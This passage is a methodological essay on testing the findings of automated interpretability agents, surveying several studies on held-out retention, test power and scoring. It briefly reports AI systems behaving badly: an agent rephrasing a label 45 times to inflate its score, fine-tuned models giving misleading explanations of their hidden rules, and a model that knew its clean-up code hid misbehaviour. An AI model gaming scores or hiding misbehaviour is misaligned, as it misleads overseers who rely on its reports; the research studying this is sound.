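The rule works because a run of failures reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. Until a finding passes, every answer is the same, so the discovery data alone determine which findings the analyst submits. Up to that point, an ordinary correction for multiple comparisons is enough. Each pass adds some dependence on the held-out set, because the analyst may choose what to try next based on which finding passed.

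Suppose an agent may test up to 100 findings and must stop once three have passed. Across all possible patterns of earlier passes and failures, it could be submitting a finding in 166,750 different situations. With a Bonferroni correction for that number, the test needs about 142 independent prompts to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations with 80% power. It would need about 75 if the agent had fixed all 100 findings in advance, and about 31 for a single finding. Adaptive testing is therefore practical, as long as the agent never sees an effect size or p-value during testing. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest estimating those afterwards on a further set of data. Failed findings can't be distinguished from unresolved ones until then either.

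When prompts come from templates, generating a new set for every round is simpler, though the researcher still has to correct for the number of tests.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's labelling agent had no limit on how often it could score its descriptions. On one feature, it tried 45 rephrasings in a row to gain 2%, without running another experiment. On 27 features, it averaged 81.6%, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring description beat both, though part of its advantage may be the winner's curse.

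InterpAgent's main result raises the same doubt. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando compared a one-shot label with up to four refined versions, using the same measures that had guided the refinement. A refined version scored highest for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If five descriptions were equally good and only noise decided their order, one of the four refined versions would still score highest 80% of the time. Comparing only the final version with the one-shot label on new prompts would show whether refinement helps.

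### The argument from low retention to unreliability

Suppose a study finds that only a quarter of an agent's findings hold on held-out prompts. The case against the agent then runs as follows:

1. Few of the findings met the criterion on the held-out prompts.
2. The test had enough power to pass most of them if they had been true.
3. The new prompts lay within the scope that the findings claimed.
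4. The criterion matched what the findings claimed.
5. Most of the findings are therefore not true as stated.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the agent has to reject at least one of them. The words "as stated" matter because a finding that fails may still be true in a narrower or weaker form.

### What researchers have measured so far

Psychologists have a direct figure for the first premise. Nakkiran and Błasiok recount that when a large collaboration repeated 97 studies with positive results, 62 failed to replicate. A limited search found no comparable figure for interpretability agents, only related studies that measure other things.

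SAEScientist-Bench has the most suitable design. Tan and colleagues gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filings, and asked them to find the best feature for each in Gemma-2 9B. The agents wrote their own test texts and submitted one feature per concept. The researchers scored each feature on texts the agents never saw, including difficult controls such as English texts about Portuguese.

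The first score measures how well a feature's activity separates texts that express the concept from the controls, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The best agent's features scored 92.9 and the experts' scored 98.9. The second score measures how much steering with the feature, which means adding its direction to the activations while the model writes, moves the text towards the concept. Here the best agent's features scored 31.5 and the experts' scored 57.8. Some of that gap may exist because the researchers used different procedures to set the steering strength for the two groups of features.

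These are average scores for submitted features, not a share of findings that passed. To get a retention rate, the researchers would have to set a minimum score in advance and count how many of the 20 submissions reached it.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) do report the shares of hypotheses that passed a test, but the hypotheses are about training transcripts instead of a model's internals. They trained a language model to play the board game Diplomacy and used automated methods to propose how its behaviour changed during training, for example that it increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona. Three language models then guessed which of two short extracts came from later in training, with and without seeing the hypothesis. A hypothesis passed if seeing it significantly improved their guesses.

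| Source of the hypotheses | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of related features | 26 of 29 | 90% |
| Single features | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Summaries by a language model | 3 of 14 | 21% |

The test wasn't cleanly held out, because when a hypothesis came from a feature, one extract in each pair came from texts that had activated that feature. That extract was therefore likely to contain the hypothesized pattern.

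Two other studies check whether findings are correct or well supported. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 84 small transformers built to carry out known programs, so the true roles of 163 components were known. The best agent chose the correct role from five labels for 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Another agent described the overall task correctly in 83% of cases.

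Written descriptions of single components did worse, with a best average score of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Khan and colleagues trace most of the stronger agents' failures to the validation stage, where the agents planned incomplete tests, wrote code that crashed or left hypotheses unresolved. These results bear directly on the argument's conclusion because they measure whether outputs are true. They don't support the claim that most outputs are wrong, at least for simple labels in models with about two components per circuit.

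In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) evaluated 30 whole research projects in mechanistic interpretability, 20 produced by agents and 10 by people. Their program, MechEvalAgent, reads a project's report, reruns its code and fills in a checklist. Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check. The problems included weak statistical significance, unreliable effect sizes and conclusions based on too few results.

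Those percentages depend on a strict rule. Bai and colleagues ran each evaluation three times and counted a check as passed only if it passed every time. If the evaluator wrongly failed a sound project on a given check in 10% of independent runs, the project would fail that check 27% of the time under this rule. The checklist also covers whether findings generalise to new data and new models. This is close to retention, but the result is a verdict on the project rather than a count of the findings that hold.

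### Whether the tests had enough power

Even a low share wouldn't settle the matter without the second premise, because a test with little power misses many true findings.

Yan and colleagues' results show how easily a weak test can mislead. One single-feature hypothesis, about power-projection vocabulary such as "dominance" and "threat", improved the models' guesses by 32%, and a hypothesis from the summaries improved them by 27%, but neither improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.09 and p = 0.65, respectively). The test could evidently miss large improvements, so the 11 summary hypotheses that failed it are better described as unresolved.

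Agents that write their own prompts face the same problem on a smaller scale. With 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 that shouldn't, a standard test has at least 80% power only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or more. That is enough to detect a feature that responds strongly to Spanish and hardly at all to English, but not to reliably detect one whose response shifts only modestly.

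### Prompts outside the claimed scope

The third premise is difficult to check because automated labels rarely include a scope. Haklay and colleagues give an example of a human-written label with this problem. Earlier researchers had called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head" in their account of the indirect object task. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show that pattern, so Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 texts from a large general collection. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

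The label could describe what the head does on any text or only on the indirect object task. The first reading is wrong more often than not, but the 42% doesn't refute the second, because general texts are outside its scope. The weaker claim that the head often attends to the previous token is true under both readings.

The example also shows why agreement with experts can't replace a held-out test. When Haklay and colleagues compared their agent's descriptions with published ones on six tasks, a description could count as wrong because the experts' account was incomplete, or as right because the language model had memorized the answer. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.1 listed the heads of the indirect object circuit and their roles without running any experiments.

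Memory didn't fully explain the agent's accuracy. Haklay and colleagues blended the experimental results with scrambled versions of them, and accuracy fell sharply once more than 70% of the blend was scrambled. With less scrambling it hardly changed, which could mean either that the agent still detected the pattern or that it recalled the answer from memory. New prompts would test a description equally well whether the agent recalled it or worked it out from the experiments, but a high retention rate on a famous circuit would be little evidence of how the agent performs on an unfamiliar one.

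### Scores that measure something else

A finding can also fail because the criterion doesn't suit it. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked experienced interpretability researchers to describe the same 27 features they had given Delphi and their own agent. The researchers could test prompts and steer the model, but their descriptions averaged 67.6%, far below the averages for both automated methods.

For one feature, Delphi's label was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% at predicting which sentences activate it. The human description added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human descriptions are more accurate but harder for a language model to apply. They judged accuracy by their own standards, so their judgment isn't independent evidence. Still, a low score could be due to the scoring as much as to the finding.

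The gap between the two scores in SAEScientist-Bench similarly shows that "this feature detects Portuguese" and "this feature makes the model write Portuguese" are separate claims. Judging by those 20 concepts, an agent's output would often pass a held-out test of the first claim and do poorly on a test of the second.

Two further studies test whether interpretability tools help someone predict what a model will do on new prompts. This differs from retention, because a description can hold on every new prompt and still add nothing to what a reader could already see.

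The first study, *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), trained 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of ten fields, such as colour or horsepower. An agent saw ten decisions and the output of one interpretability tool, and had to predict the decisions on up to 90 other inputs.

Some copies explained their rule truthfully when asked, and for those, asking worked at least as well as any tool. When the copies gave no explanation or a misleading one, gradient-based attribution, which estimates how much each field affects the decision, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and a method that reads predictions from intermediate layers gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores tracked which fields decided the answer,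 while the other methods' outputs mostly reflected each field's identity and value.

The second study, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), used behaviour that nobody had planted. It introduced CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model did so in 1 of 30.

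Karvonen and colleagues used each edit as a question with a known answer. They showed an agent the conversation and the proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. They counted an edit as effective if it had changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was at most 15 points. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, an edit with no effect would almost never appear to change the rate by 50 points.

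Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder with labelled features, a model that answers questions about activations, or a model that describes activations in words. None of the tools helped agents do better than reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models and for agents built on models from three companies.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The tool that describes activations in words gave a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agents ablate or patch anything, because an agent that can intervene could run the experiment it is supposed to predict. Their result is therefore evidence against inferring causes from reading activations, but it doesn't apply to findings that rest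 on ablation.

### Whether a cheap filter is enough

Someone who uses these methods may accept the whole argument but not mind low retention, reasoning that an automated method only has to suggest hypotheses and a held-out test can discard the bad ones. In the invented example with 1,000 components, only 25% of the uncorrected list passed on 40 new prompts, but about 16 of the 17 that passed were real.

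Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent also cost little, between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature. If a quarter of its descriptions held up, each of those would cost at most about $7, plus the price of the test. A method with 25% retention and a good filter could be more useful than a careful researcher who produces one finding a month. With a good filter, low retention makes the method more expensive but doesn't make the remaining findings less reliable.

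InterpAgent already works somewhat like this. It deliberately proposes too many features, then uses a language model to screen them, keeping between 0.2% and 4.0%. The language model screens for how coherent a feature looks and doesn't test its effect on held-out prompts, so the share kept is not a retention rate and the screen can't replace a held-out filter.

The filter needs enough prompts, but for rare behaviours there may be very few. Suppose an agent proposes 100 findings, of which 5 are real, each with an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. The table shows how many would pass the filter on average.

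| Held-out prompts | Test | Real findings kept, of 5 | False findings kept, of 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% level, uncorrected | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 10 | Bonferroni | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 5% level, uncorrected | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | Bonferroni | 5.0 | 0.02 |

The strict test removes nearly all the false findings and keeps all the real ones when there are 200 prompts. With only 10, the researcher has to choose between a list of findings that is more than half false and one that is almost always empty.

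If a behaviour occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a researcher would have to search about 100,000 conversations to find ten examples. An agent could write more examples, but they would test the finding only in circumstances the agent thought of. Testing each revision of the finding on the same ten real examples would bring back the problem of adaptive reuse.

Testing on more prompts doesn't catch every kind of error. A finding that rests on a confound will pass a held-out filter if the confound is also present in the new prompts, as the feature that followed the word "keys" would have. The filter also can't recover findings the method never proposed. This matters when someone uses an agent to check that a model has no dangerous mechanism, because an empty list may only mean that the agent searched badly.

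People often most want these tools for the behaviours that are hardest to test. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic, where most of them work, uses activation-reading tools in its published safety assessments, typically where nobody knows the right answer. In one assessment, Anthropic concluded that a model knew its clean-up code was hiding misbehaviour. Karvonen and colleagues still value the tools because they provide evidence about internal states that no other method can, but think causal claims based on them should count only as "suggestive evidence". Where possible, they would check such a claim by changing the prompt or the activations, though they warn that it is often hard to design a change that isolates the supposed cause. They also suggest stating separately what a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.
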